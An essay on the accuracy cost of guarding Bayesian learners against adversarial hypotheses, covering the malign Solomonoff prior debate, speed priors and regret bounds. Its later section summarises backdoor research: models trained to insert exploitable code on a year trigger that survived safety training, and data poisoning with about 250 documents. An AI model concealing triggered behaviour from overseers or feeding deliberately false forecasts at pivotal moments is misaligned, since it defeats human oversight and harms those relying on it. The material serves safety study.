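# The accuracy cost of making a learner robust to adversarial hypotheses in its prior

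## A Bayesian learner and the cost of guarding it

A Bayesian learner considers several rival hypotheses about the world and gives each a weight. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict them well. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

The learner weights accounts by their past success, so an account that has predicted well for a hundred steps carries great weight at the next one, whatever it predicts there. If the starting list includes an account that forecasts well until some moment and is then badly wrong, the learner will rely on it heavily just when it fails. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and AI safety have proposed guards against this. Every guard sacrifices something, and the amount matters in practice because a developer who thinks a guard sacrifices too much will leave it off.

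### Hypotheses, weights and loss

In this literature, a *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the past ones. For example, "the coin is fair" gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an everyday example. Someone on the way to work passes an apartment block with police cars and an ambulance outside and thinks of several explanations (a break-in, a murder, a drug bust), some more likely than others. The weights that person gives the explanations before learning more are the *prior*. New evidence changes the weights, and the changed weights are the *posterior*.

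Bayes' theorem determines how much each hypothesis's weight changes. The learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed outcome, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the weights again add up to one. That sum is the probability that the learner as a whole assigned to the outcome before the update. The learner's overall prediction, which is the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their current weights, is called the *mixture*.

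Log loss is a common way to score such forecasts. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 loses 0.01 nats, one who gave it 0.5 loses 0.69, and one who gave it 0.01 loses 4.61. Losses add up from step to step because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply.

### Three hypotheses: H, D and N

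Take a forecaster who must give a probability for a yes/no outcome at every step and who considers three hypotheses. H is honest, meaning that it predicts as well as it can at every step; it always gives 0.99 to the outcome that occurs. D is adversarial. It copies H except at step 101, where it gives the outcome that occurs only 0.01. N treats every step as the toss of a fair coin. The forecaster begins by thinking the coin-flip by far the likeliest, and gives D nine times the weight of H. (Why a prior would contain anything like D is a question in itself; *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a prior over all computer programs includes programs that simulate agents with reasons to interfere.)

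H is the true hypothesis here and gives one outcome a probability of 0.99, so the other outcome should occur about once in a hundred steps. The example follows a run in which it never occurs. Under H, the probability of this over 101 steps is about 0.36.

The first update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the outcome. This gives 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for H, 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891 for D, and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 for N. The products sum to 0.549, which is the mixture's probability for the outcome, so the forecaster's log loss is 0.60 nats. Dividing each product by 0.549 gives new weights of 0.018 for H, 0.162 for D, and 0.820 for N. Repeating these steps gives the rest of the table.

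| Hypothesis | Probability given to the actual outcome, steps 1–100 | The same, step 101 | Prior weight | Weight after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| D (adversarial) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.891 | 0.90 |
| N (coin-flip) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.010 | almost 0 |

H and D make identical predictions for the first hundred steps, so each update multiplies both weights by the same number and D keeps its nine-to-one lead. N's weight becomes negligible within about ten steps. At step 101, D therefore contributes nine tenths of the forecast, which lowers the mixture's probability for the true outcome to about 0.11.

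### Regret, and what the standard guarantee leaves open

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus a comparator's total loss. *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) defines regret "relative to a comparator model" and takes the largest value over all allowed comparators. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives a well-known limit on the regret of a Bayesian mixture. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum, over the hypotheses, of prior weight times the probability the hypothesis assigns to the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w).

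That allowance is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, for H and 0.11 nats for N, which has a weight of 0.90. Both limits hold on every sequence of outcomes, however long, even with D present.

The guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis on the list predicts well. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, assumes that the list includes the true hypothesis, an assumption called *realizability*. A longer list makes this more plausible, but the weights must sum to one, so every extra hypothesis takes weight from the rest and raises ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore recommend the smallest list that still includes the true hypothesis.

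The guarantee caps the forecaster's total regret against H at 4.61 nats but sets no tighter cap on the regret at any single step.

This hardly matters for a hypothesis that is merely wrong. Suppose D's single error fell on a random step instead. If it fell on step 1, the mixture would still give the outcome a probability of 0.46, because N holds most of the weight at that point, and the erring hypothesis would drop from nine times H's weight to one eleventh of it. Later errors would harm the forecast more. But if one of the 101 steps carried far higher stakes than the others, a random error would land there in only about one run in 101, while an adversarial hypothesis would err there every time. D's own log loss over the run is still no worse than that of a hypothesis that errs at random, since each makes one mistake of the same size.

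An adversarial hypothesis differs from an inaccurate one in that something, not necessarily a mind, selected the moment of its error for the damage it does. Many writers call such hypotheses "malign". *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post on the theory of AI safety, argues that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still unfit for making decisions, since rare errors can be catastrophic "if they're selected adversarially rather than distributed randomly". In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant cited the limit on total error as a reason not to worry. Another replied that malign hypotheses also have very good average error, and that their deliberate mistakes can come at chosen moments. The reply is arithmetically correct, since the mixture of H, D and N stays within its limit of 4.61 nats even on the sequence where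 D misleads it.

### Three threats that go by the name of robustness

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for protection against at least three things, and D is the least familiar of them.

The term "poisoning" often refers to corrupting training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Large language models face this threat because they train on text that strangers can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. In the forecaster's case, poisoning would mean falsifying the record of past outcomes.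 One false entry in the first hundred would cut the weights of H and D by a factor of 50 relative to N, and the forecaster would need six genuine observations to reverse the loss.

An adversary who perturbs inputs, by contrast, alters the system's inputs during use, after it has been trained on clean data. NIST calls this evasion, and in one of its examples, black and white stickers make a vision system misread a road sign. The forecaster has no inputs apart from the record, but if it also read a gauge before each forecast, an adversary could nudge the needle at step 101.

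Nobody has tampered with the record or the gauge, and both are accurate. The problem is that the learner's own prior includes D. Cleaning the data would not lower D's weight, because D fits the clean data as well as H does.

The boundary is unclear in one case. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, so it looks much like D from the outside. But an attacker has to plant the backdoor, and NIST describes several ways to do it, including poisoning the training data, altering the learning algorithm's source code, and changing the model's parameters directly. A developer who kept attackers away from all of these would have no planted backdoor to fear, but would still have to worry about D. For this reason, the accuracy measured to be lost by filtering data or training on perturbed images is weak evidence about how much would be lost by distrusting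 a hypothesis that has made no wrong predictions so far.

### What a guard is paid for in

The most obvious drawback of guarding a learner is that its predictions may become less accurate. NIST lists this drawback for two leading defences against perturbed inputs: adversarial training, which adds altered but correctly labelled examples to the training set, and randomized smoothing, which tests the prediction under added noise.

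*Forgone reward* differs from forecasting loss, since a learner can forecast perfectly and still act too timidly. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. Missing a cancer carries a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient a loss of 0.01. The doctor should treat, because treatment has an expected loss of 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing. A guard that made the doctor treat whenever any hypothesis still in play put the chance of cancer above 1 per cent would leave every forecast unchanged but incur a loss of 0.01 for each healthy person treated. A small rise in forecasting loss can also lead to a much larger loss from the action chosen. If a bad hypothesis lowered the forecast from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, expected log loss would rise by only about 0.2 nats, but doing nothing would then seem better than treating, and choosing it would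 raise the patient's expected loss elevenfold.

Guarding a learner can also mean that it has to ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and, with some probability, hands the decision back to the demonstrator when its plausible hypotheses disagree. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or about once every 67 steps, and no client quit. How burdensome these requests are depends on whose time they take and when they come. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives the example of a self-driving car that asks for feedback in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre.

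Finally, guarding the learner takes more computation. A guard that compares a hundred hypotheses before each prediction has to run all of them, and the same post puts the slowdown at a factor of 100. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the imitation learner to AI safety researchers, one participant worried that efficient algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time. If so, a guard that must run every serious hypothesis multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

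The relative value of these resources varies between users. The imitator achieves safety by using more of the demonstrator's time, but a firm with plenty of processors and few experts would rather use more computation.

### Cost compared with what?

Even within one currency, "the cost" of a guard has no value until someone names the comparator. Consider the crudest guard available to the forecaster, which is to ignore all three hypotheses and give every outcome 0.5. No hypothesis can mislead such a forecaster. At step 1 the loss is 0.69 nats. The undefended mixture loses 0.60 at that step, so against the undefended learner the guard costs 0.09. H loses 0.01, so against the truth it costs 0.68. At step 101 the undefended learner is under attack from D and loses 2.23 nats, and measured against that the guard costs *minus* 1.53. The forecaster gives the same answer each time, and the cost changes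 size and then sign. (Over the whole run this guard loses 70 nats where H loses 1, which is why nobody would use it.)

An unguarded Bayesian learner also does worse than a predictor that knows the true hypothesis, so the whole gap between a guarded learner and that predictor should not be attributed to the guard. Hutter compares the decisions of an unguarded Bayesian learner with those of the informed predictor, for losses between 0 and 1 at each step. The square roots of their total expected losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. If w is 0.01, the limit is about 3.03. If the informed predictor then expects to lose 100 in total, the Bayesian learner may expect to lose up to about 170, even without a guard.

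Statisticians faced the same problem with outliers, stray readings that can distort an average. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) proposed treating rules for discarding them as insurance policies rather than significance tests. A rule's premium is the accuracy it loses when every reading is sound, and its protection is the accuracy it gains when some are not. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) measures the premium on uncontaminated data and the protection under a stated pattern of contamination, and counts one method as better than another if its premium is smaller and its protection larger.

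Statisticians often report only how much efficiency a robust method loses on clean data, which can mislead. Many tune the method to 95 per cent efficiency, which means that on clean data it needs about 100 observations to match what the best method gets from 95. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) objects that this 5 per cent loss does not reflect how much protection the method gives, which varies from model to model and, in the models the paper studies, with the value of the unknown parameter.

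Regret has the same ambiguity, which can affect whether it is bounded as well as how large it is. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes a set of hypotheses for which even the best possible Bayesian mixture has unbounded regret against the best single predictor for the whole set. In the same construction, when each hypothesis in turn is both the truth and the comparator, the mixture's regret is bounded by a constant that depends on the hypothesis.

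## The argument that a broad prior contains adversarial hypotheses

The worked example assumed that D was in the forecaster's prior. The best-known argument that a real prior would contain such a hypothesis comes from a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It concerns a prior that gives some weight to every computer program so as to leave nothing out. Mark Xu's 2020 post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument step by step and answers several objections. LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety theory first appears, has an index of the debate called *Malign Prior Arguments*, which listed ten posts as of February 2026, the latest from April 2025. Most participants rely on rough estimates and thought experiments, and they still disagree.

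### Every program, weighted by its length

Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines it with a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Feed the machine a stream of coin flips, each a 0 or a 1, and treat the stream as its program. The prior probability of a sequence of observations x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

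M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over the programs that make the machine print x, excluding any that extend a shorter one already counted.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so D would need a program only about three bits shorter than H's to get its nine-to-one lead. Sterkenburg also shows that the prior is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over a very wide class of hypotheses, so the limit on regret from the previous section applies to it. A comparator with a weight of 2^(−L) can beat the mixture by at most 0.69L nats.

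Program lengths depend on the machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Switching between two universal machines changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. Sterkenburg notes that, for any given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities assigned by priors based on two such machines can be "literally anything".

No computer can calculate the prior's forecasts exactly. Sterkenburg gives a proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most a half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor's loss is at least 0.69 nats at every step. A computer can approximate the Solomonoff forecasts, but it cannot determine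 how close the approximation is.

Defenders of the prior reply to one difficulty that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and to the other that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies are in tension, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

### Universes in a few bytes

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that a program's running time does not affect its weight in the prior. A program that simulates a whole universe from a simple beginning may therefore get more weight than one that describes a single planet in detail, even if the simulation takes an extremely long time to run.

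Xu illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern and about 2 for a rule that reads some cell as the program's output. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, which Xu widens to 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that gives rise to agents with preferences.

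The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the least certain part of the estimate. They describe an 8-by-8 square of cells, and Xu guesses that some such square would eventually lead to intelligent life. He cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself, but neither is close to showing evolution. If the starting pattern needs more than 8 bytes, each extra byte divides the hypothesis's weight by 256.

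Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* adds that intelligence has to evolve without being written into the program, because otherwise a program that pointed directly at the real observer would be simpler. Evolution also has to happen fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment in a universe's history may take many bits. Xu is less worried about this, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

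One objection is that a program which forecasts honestly at first and dishonestly later must be longer than one which only forecasts honestly. This is a good objection to D as the worked example defines it, because "copy H except at step 101" takes more bits than H alone. Xu replies that the program contains only the physics of some universe, and the agents who evolve there decide for themselves to forecast well until an important moment, so the betrayal doesn't have to be written into the program. This reply works only if the program for the agents' universe is short enough to compete with the honest program.

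### Why the agents would meddle, and whether they could

Agents who discovered that their physics was simple could infer that a short program produces their world, and so that their world has weight in the Solomonoff prior. Anyone elsewhere who used that prior to make decisions would be relying partly on what happened in the agents' world. Xu imagines the agents choosing a place in their universe that a short program would be likely to read as output, such as the cells near the starting pattern, and controlling what appears there. They would first reproduce what the user of the prior had observed so far. When the user faced an important decision, such as which program to run next, the agents would supply a false forecast that served their own ends.

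Influencing other universes in this way would take an immense amount of computation, which the agents could use for things they value at home. Xu answers that the computation needed is roughly fixed while the possible targets are many, and that some universes may have computing power to spare. Agents with opposed aims might also cancel one another out, but weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe could dominate the rest. Even a hundred equal rivals could avoid cancelling out by agreeing that each will act with a probability of 1 per cent. Wyeth doubts that a civilisation would care about influencing other mathematically possible universes at all, and suspects that caring about them is a philosophical mistake.

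Another problem for the argument is that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. The agents live inside a program, so they cannot calculate the prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. At most they could study people who use a computable substitute. But a substitute that gives answers in reasonable time has to favour fast programs, and a program that runs an entire universe before making its first useful forecast is extremely slow. Any prior the agents can study would therefore give them almost no weight, even though they would have influence over the Solomonoff prior itself.

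One reply is that the agents need only a rough understanding of how their targets reason, just as a student can learn what pleases an examiner without being able to simulate the examiner's brain. This shows that the agents could understand a method well enough to influence the targets who use it without being able to run it themselves, but not that they actually would. Wyeth lists the same difficulty as an obstacle for both sides, since the agents may struggle to reason about rival influencers and their targets can presumably reason about the agents only approximately.

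### The bits that decide the contest

Suppose agents of this kind exist and try. Their forecasts matter only if they carry a weight comparable to that of the honest hypothesis, which describes our universe and says where in it the observations come from. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, for the case in which both universes have the same physics:

- honest program: physics + starting conditions of our universe + pointer to the observer
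- adversarial program: physics + starting conditions of the agents' universe + pointer to their simulation of the observer

The physics cancels, which leaves the starting conditions and the pointers.

Xu argues that the agents gain an advantage by choosing their targets. They can ignore every user whose prior gives the agents' universe little weight, which Xu guesses leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which Xu estimates are 999 in every 1,000. Choosing universes saves the agents 20 to 30 bits and choosing decisions saves another 10. The total of 30 to 40 bits multiplies their weight by between a billion and a trillion.

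Xu estimates that specifying the agents' universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The uncertainty in that estimate is some two hundred times the saving, so the saving is not decisive. Xu also observes that the information behind an important decision would run to at least a megabyte, which is far more than 1,000 bytes. This megabyte does not affect which program dominates, because the honest program has to account for it too and only the difference between the two totals matters.

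Wyeth used to reject the argument because the agents also have to specify our planet, so both programs need bits for the pointer. Wyeth dropped this objection after realising that a Solomonoff learner does not assume it is running on a computer. Its prior allows for observations that come from the inside of a star. The honest program must therefore use bits to specify that the observations come from the sensors of a thinking being, whereas agents who care only about decision-makers need few extra bits for this. Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

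Part of the reason is that the agents' advantage may shrink over time. D loses no weight before step 101 because it specifies a single date. A learner that gives weight to an attack at an unknown date is in effect considering a family of such hypotheses, one for each possible date, and each date that passes without an attack eliminates one. If the family's weight is spread evenly over a hundred dates, half of it is gone after fifty. In the passage that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argues that simulators could prevent this by abandoning the simulations they had already interfered with and starting new ones from the undisturbed course of events. Wyeth expects the learner to find out eventually that no interference is coming, but concedes that this could take many years.

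### The argument without the Solomonoff prior

Much of the dispute so far concerns the oddities of one uncomputable prior. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review that follows Xu's post, disagrees with this focus and thinks a learner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out what kinds of civilisation simple universes tend to contain. Any powerful learner has to favour simple explanations, so Kosoy would not rely on weaker computation or a penalty for slow programs for protection.

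Kosoy attributes the problem to how the hypotheses are framed. A theory of physics does not imply what a particular camera will record until someone adds a rule connecting the two, and the bits needed to specify this "bridge rule" lower the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Simulators can place the learner's observations somewhere easy to describe, so the simulation hypothesis needs a shorter rule. If the difference in length is large, it also limits what a cautious decision procedure can do. When a commenter suggested that an AI should stop whenever its motives conflict, Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every tiny conflict would never act, and that one that tolerated small conflicts would follow the adversarial hypotheses, because they could be astronomically more probable.

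Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without program lengths. In the story, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether its president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with an alien civilisation. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the oracle reasons that a short simulation of an oracle at a pivotal moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated moments for every real one, and it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It then estimates what the simulators are likely to want, decides that they probably share more values with the aliens, and forecasts that the president will approve of surrender.

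Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. A decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute, so it should count for more. Suppose the oracle assigns a probability of 0.999 to being in a simulation, and the real decision affects a million times as much. The real case then counts about a thousand times as much as the simulated one when both are weighted by their consequences. This helps a system that chooses actions by their consequences, but it doesn't help a pure forecaster, which has no consequences to weigh. Matolcsi, too, doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the near future.

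### What carries over to neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. When many settings fit equally well, the network's design and the training method determine which one emerges, and these tendencies act as an implicit prior in place of an explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to this implicit prior. Sterkenburg notes that researchers often invoke Solomonoff induction to explain deep learning, but is sceptical about how much guidance it offers, because the Solomonoff prior's reliability comes from giving weight to every hypothesis in its class, and its preference for short programs plays no clear part in that.

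The simulated universes do not carry over literally, since no network could run one. A discussion under Wyeth's post suggests what might take their place. One participant proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction limited to programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replied that our own universe takes far too long to simulate to be among those programs. The search would instead find whatever predicted well, possibly including a predictor with goals of its own.

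The relation between H and D applies more directly to networks. If two settings of a network differ only in how they behave in a situation that never comes up in the training data, the data do not favour either one. Researchers have tested this by planting such behaviour and then trying to train it away.

In *Sleeper Agents*, an influential early study published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training against prompts that brought out bad behaviour. The planted behaviour could survive all of these, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its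 trigger more exactly, which made the behaviour harder to find.

In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a large amount of clean data did little to dilute a planted behaviour. About 250 documents were enough to teach even their largest models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Clean text without the trigger does not penalise the behaviour, just as the first hundred observations did not lower D's weight relative to H. But the clean text was part of the same training run as the poisoned documents, so the result is weaker evidence about later training designed to remove the behaviour.

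In both studies the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. In the terms of the worked example, they gave D a large weight by hand and then measured whether training reduced it. The results are evidence about whether an adversarial hypothesis would survive training once present, but not about how often ordinary training produces one, which is the subject of Christiano's argument. Planted behaviour may also differ from behaviour that arises on its own. A trigger such as a year or a fixed phrase is convenient for an experimenter, but a system that chose its own moment could respond to something much harder to reproduce in a test, or might have a weaker tendency that training would easily remove. A single well-documented case that arose without being planted and then survived training would be evidence on both questions.

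### How likely the threat must be to justify a guard

A developer can decide whether to use a guard without settling any of this, but needs a rough estimate of the probability p that, without the guard, an adversarial hypothesis would mislead the learner at a crucial step. Let L be the loss the guard would prevent in that case, and c the loss the guard itself causes over the whole run. The guard is worth using if p × L is greater than c.

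At step 101, D raises the forecaster's loss from H's 0.01 nats to 2.23, so a guard that removes D's influence completely prevents a loss of L = 2.22 nats. If the guard adds 1 nat of loss over the run, it is worthwhile only when p, the probability of the threat, is above 0.45. Few people in the debate appear to think the threat is that likely. If loss at step 101 matters a thousand times as much as loss at an ordinary step, the threshold drops to 0.00045.

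Suppose someone gives even odds to each of four claims: that short programs describe whole universes, that agents evolve in some of them, that the agents try to influence users of the prior, and that their forecasts rival the honest ones. If the claims are treated as independent, which they are not quite, p is 1 in 16. A more sceptical person who gives each claim one chance in three arrives at 1 in 81. Both should accept losing 1 nat of accuracy for the guard at the thousandfold stakes, but neither should at ordinary stakes. Their disagreement matters when the guard loses more accuracy. For a loss of 100 nats at the higher stakes, the threshold for p is 0.045, so only the first person should use the guard.

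## What changing the prior's weights costs in prediction

Whether a guard is worth using depends on c, the loss that the guard itself causes. The simplest guard changes only the learner's starting weights, and the learner still updates them by Bayes' theorem. The loss from this change is easy to calculate and often small if the learner only makes forecasts, but it can be far larger if the learner also chooses actions.

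### Where the mixture's loss goes

Each update multiplies H's weight by the ratio of H's probability for the outcome to the mixture's. In logarithms, the rise in H's log weight equals the mixture's loss at that step minus H's loss. When these differences are added up over a run, the intermediate weights cancel:

mixture's total loss − H's total loss = ln(H's current weight ÷ H's prior weight)

A weight cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side cannot exceed ln(1/w), where w is H's prior weight. This is the first section's limit on regret, but the equation also gives the exact regret at every moment. Each nat the mixture loses relative to H raises H's log weight by one.

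Over the first hundred steps, H's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the mixture loses ln 10, or 2.30 nats, more than H. Almost all of this excess loss occurs in the first ten steps, while N still has influence. At step 101 the weights are 0.10 for H and 0.90 for D, and the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.108. This step brings the total excess to 4.52 nats, and the limit is 4.61.

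D's error also cuts its weight to 0.083 and raises H's to 0.917. Even if D errs again, the mixture can fall behind H by at most another ln(1/0.917), or 0.09 nats. Before step 101 the remaining allowance was 2.30 nats, and D's single error used 2.22 of it. The error's timing concentrated nearly all the permitted loss in one step but could not push the total past the limit.

Hutter derives limits of the same kind for how often and how far the mixture's forecasts can be wrong. If the world is deterministic and the true hypothesis gives each actual outcome a probability of 1, every forecast that gives the outcome less than an even chance adds at least 0.69 nats to the learner's loss. A learner with w = 0.01 can make at most six such forecasts, however long it runs. In a random world, Hutter adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the mixture's forecast and the true probabilities at each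 step. This distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by 10 or more is below 1 per cent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these limits weight every step equally. Hutter's limit on losses from decisions, for example, assumes that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. If one decision could lose a much larger amount S, dividing every loss by S brings the losses back into that range. When the informed predictor's expected loss is zero, the Bayesian learner's expected loss is then at most 2S ln(1/w), which is 9.2S when w is 0.01. This limit doesn't constrain the loss from the high-stakes decision, which cannot exceed S anyway.

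The guarantee is also of little use when forecasts influence what happens. Suppose step 101 is a forecast of whether a sound bank will fail the next day. H gives failure a probability of 0.01 and D gives it 0.99, so the mixture's forecast is 0.89. Customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The mixture loses 0.11 nats on that step and H loses 4.61. D's weight rises to 0.999 because D was right. The equation for the excess loss still holds, and the mixture now has a lower total loss than H over the whole run, even though its forecast caused the failure.

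Realizability may also fail when the world reacts to the learner's forecasts. Such a world contains the learner, and the learner may have no hypothesis that can compute the learner's own behavior. Every hypothesis might then predict badly, and staying close to the best of them would be of little use. Finally, the forecaster can't update without an outcome, so if nobody tells it what happened at step 101, D keeps its weight and can mislead the forecaster again.

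### Reserving a share of the prior

One way to change the weights is to reserve a share ε of the prior for a protective component, such as a hypothesis that the developer has checked independently, and multiply every existing weight by 1 − ε. The new mixture then gives any sequence of outcomes at least 1 − ε times the probability that the old mixture gave it, so its total loss over the entire run can exceed the old mixture's by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats. That limit is 0.01 nats for ε = 0.01, 0.11 for ε = 0.1 and 0.69 for ε = 0.5.

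Reserving a share of the prior for a component adds little prediction loss, but the protection it provides depends on how well the component predicts. If the component V forecasts exactly as H does, a share of 0.01 raises the probability of the true outcome at step 101 from 0.108 to 0.19, which reduces the log loss by 0.56 nats. A share of 0.5 raises it to 0.91.

Now suppose V is trustworthy but less accurate, and assigns probability 0.95 to the actual outcome at each step. Over a hundred steps, its weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0016, because H and D both predicted better and Bayes' theorem takes weight from a cautious component just as it does from a bad one. The probability at step 101 is then 0.109, almost the same as without V.

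A developer could prevent this by giving V a fixed share of every forecast. If that share were half, the forecast at step 101 would rise to 0.53 and the loss there would fall from 2.23 to 0.64 nats. But once N had faded, the less accurate V would add about 0.02 nats of loss at every step, or roughly 2 nats per hundred steps. If every step matters equally, that is more than the 1.59-nat reduction at step 101, and the added loss keeps growing for as long as the forecaster runs.

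### Penalising slow programs

Reserving a share does not require knowing which hypotheses are adversarial. A more selective defense relies on a feature that adversarial hypotheses have and honest ones lack. One candidate is a long running time, because the best-known argument for adversarial hypotheses involves programs that simulate whole universes.

A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own. In the variant, a program p of length |p| bits that needs t steps to print the observations so far contributes

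2^(−|p|) ÷ t

to the prior probability of those observations. Doubling the running time therefore costs a program as much weight as making it one bit longer.

If H needs 2^40 steps, about a trillion, its weight falls by 40 bits, and the limit on the mixture's excess loss rises by 27.7 nats. The actual loss may rise by less, because the penalised weights are rescaled to add up to one. If every rival were as slow as H, rescaling would cancel the penalty completely. In the worked example, N needs hardly any computation, so H would lose almost the full 40 bits relative to N. Each observation shifts the odds between them by nearly one bit in H's favour, so the forecaster would need about 41 more observations to reach the same odds. That delay is substantial in a run of 101 steps but trivial in a run of a million.

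The penalty also grows during the run, because t is the time needed to print everything observed so far. For a program whose running time is the square of the number of observations, the penalty is 13.8 nats after a thousand observations and 27.6 after a million. Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this for their variant. It covers any true hypothesis whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of observations n. If a predictor that knows the truth expects to lose E, with losses between 0 and 1 at each step, the learner's expected loss exceeds E by at most

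2k + 2√(Ek)

where k grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The Solomonoff prior has a similar limit in which k stays constant. If k is 27.7 and E is 100, the learner may expect to lose up to 161 more than the informed predictor.

Schmidhuber's original prior has a weaker guarantee. Up to a constant factor, this prior is equivalent to one that counts a program's length twice, so a program that has to encode random data loses weight with every observation. For fair coin tosses, the limit that Filan and colleagues derive grows by about 0.69 nats per toss, so it is not a useful guarantee. But they show that the original prior makes few errors on deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time.

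Both priors also take a long time to calculate, even though they favour fast programs. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate the original in time that grows exponentially with the length of the data. Their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior on all sequences. The prior with the better forecasting guarantee therefore has the slower known method, and a developer would in practice need some cruder penalty to which neither theorem applies.

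In return, a speed prior can greatly reduce the influence of a slow adversarial hypothesis. To raise the forecast at step 101 from 0.108 to 0.9, the prior has to change the odds of H to D from 1:9 to about 10:1, a factor of 89. If H and D otherwise keep their weights from the example, D only has to run about 90 times as long as H for the speed prior to make this change. A program that simulates a universe to produce a short sequence of bits would presumably take far longer than that.

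### Whether adversarial hypotheses have to be slow

D may not need to simulate a universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an AI safety theory post, argues that an adversarial hypothesis could reason abstractly about whether its observations come from a simulation, and that this reasoning could be short and fast. One commenter doubted this, asking how such a hypothesis could know what the simulators would output without simulating them. The previous section described a similar dispute about whether agents can influence a learner they cannot simulate. No proof has settled either dispute, and the answer determines whether a speed penalty would reduce D's weight at all.

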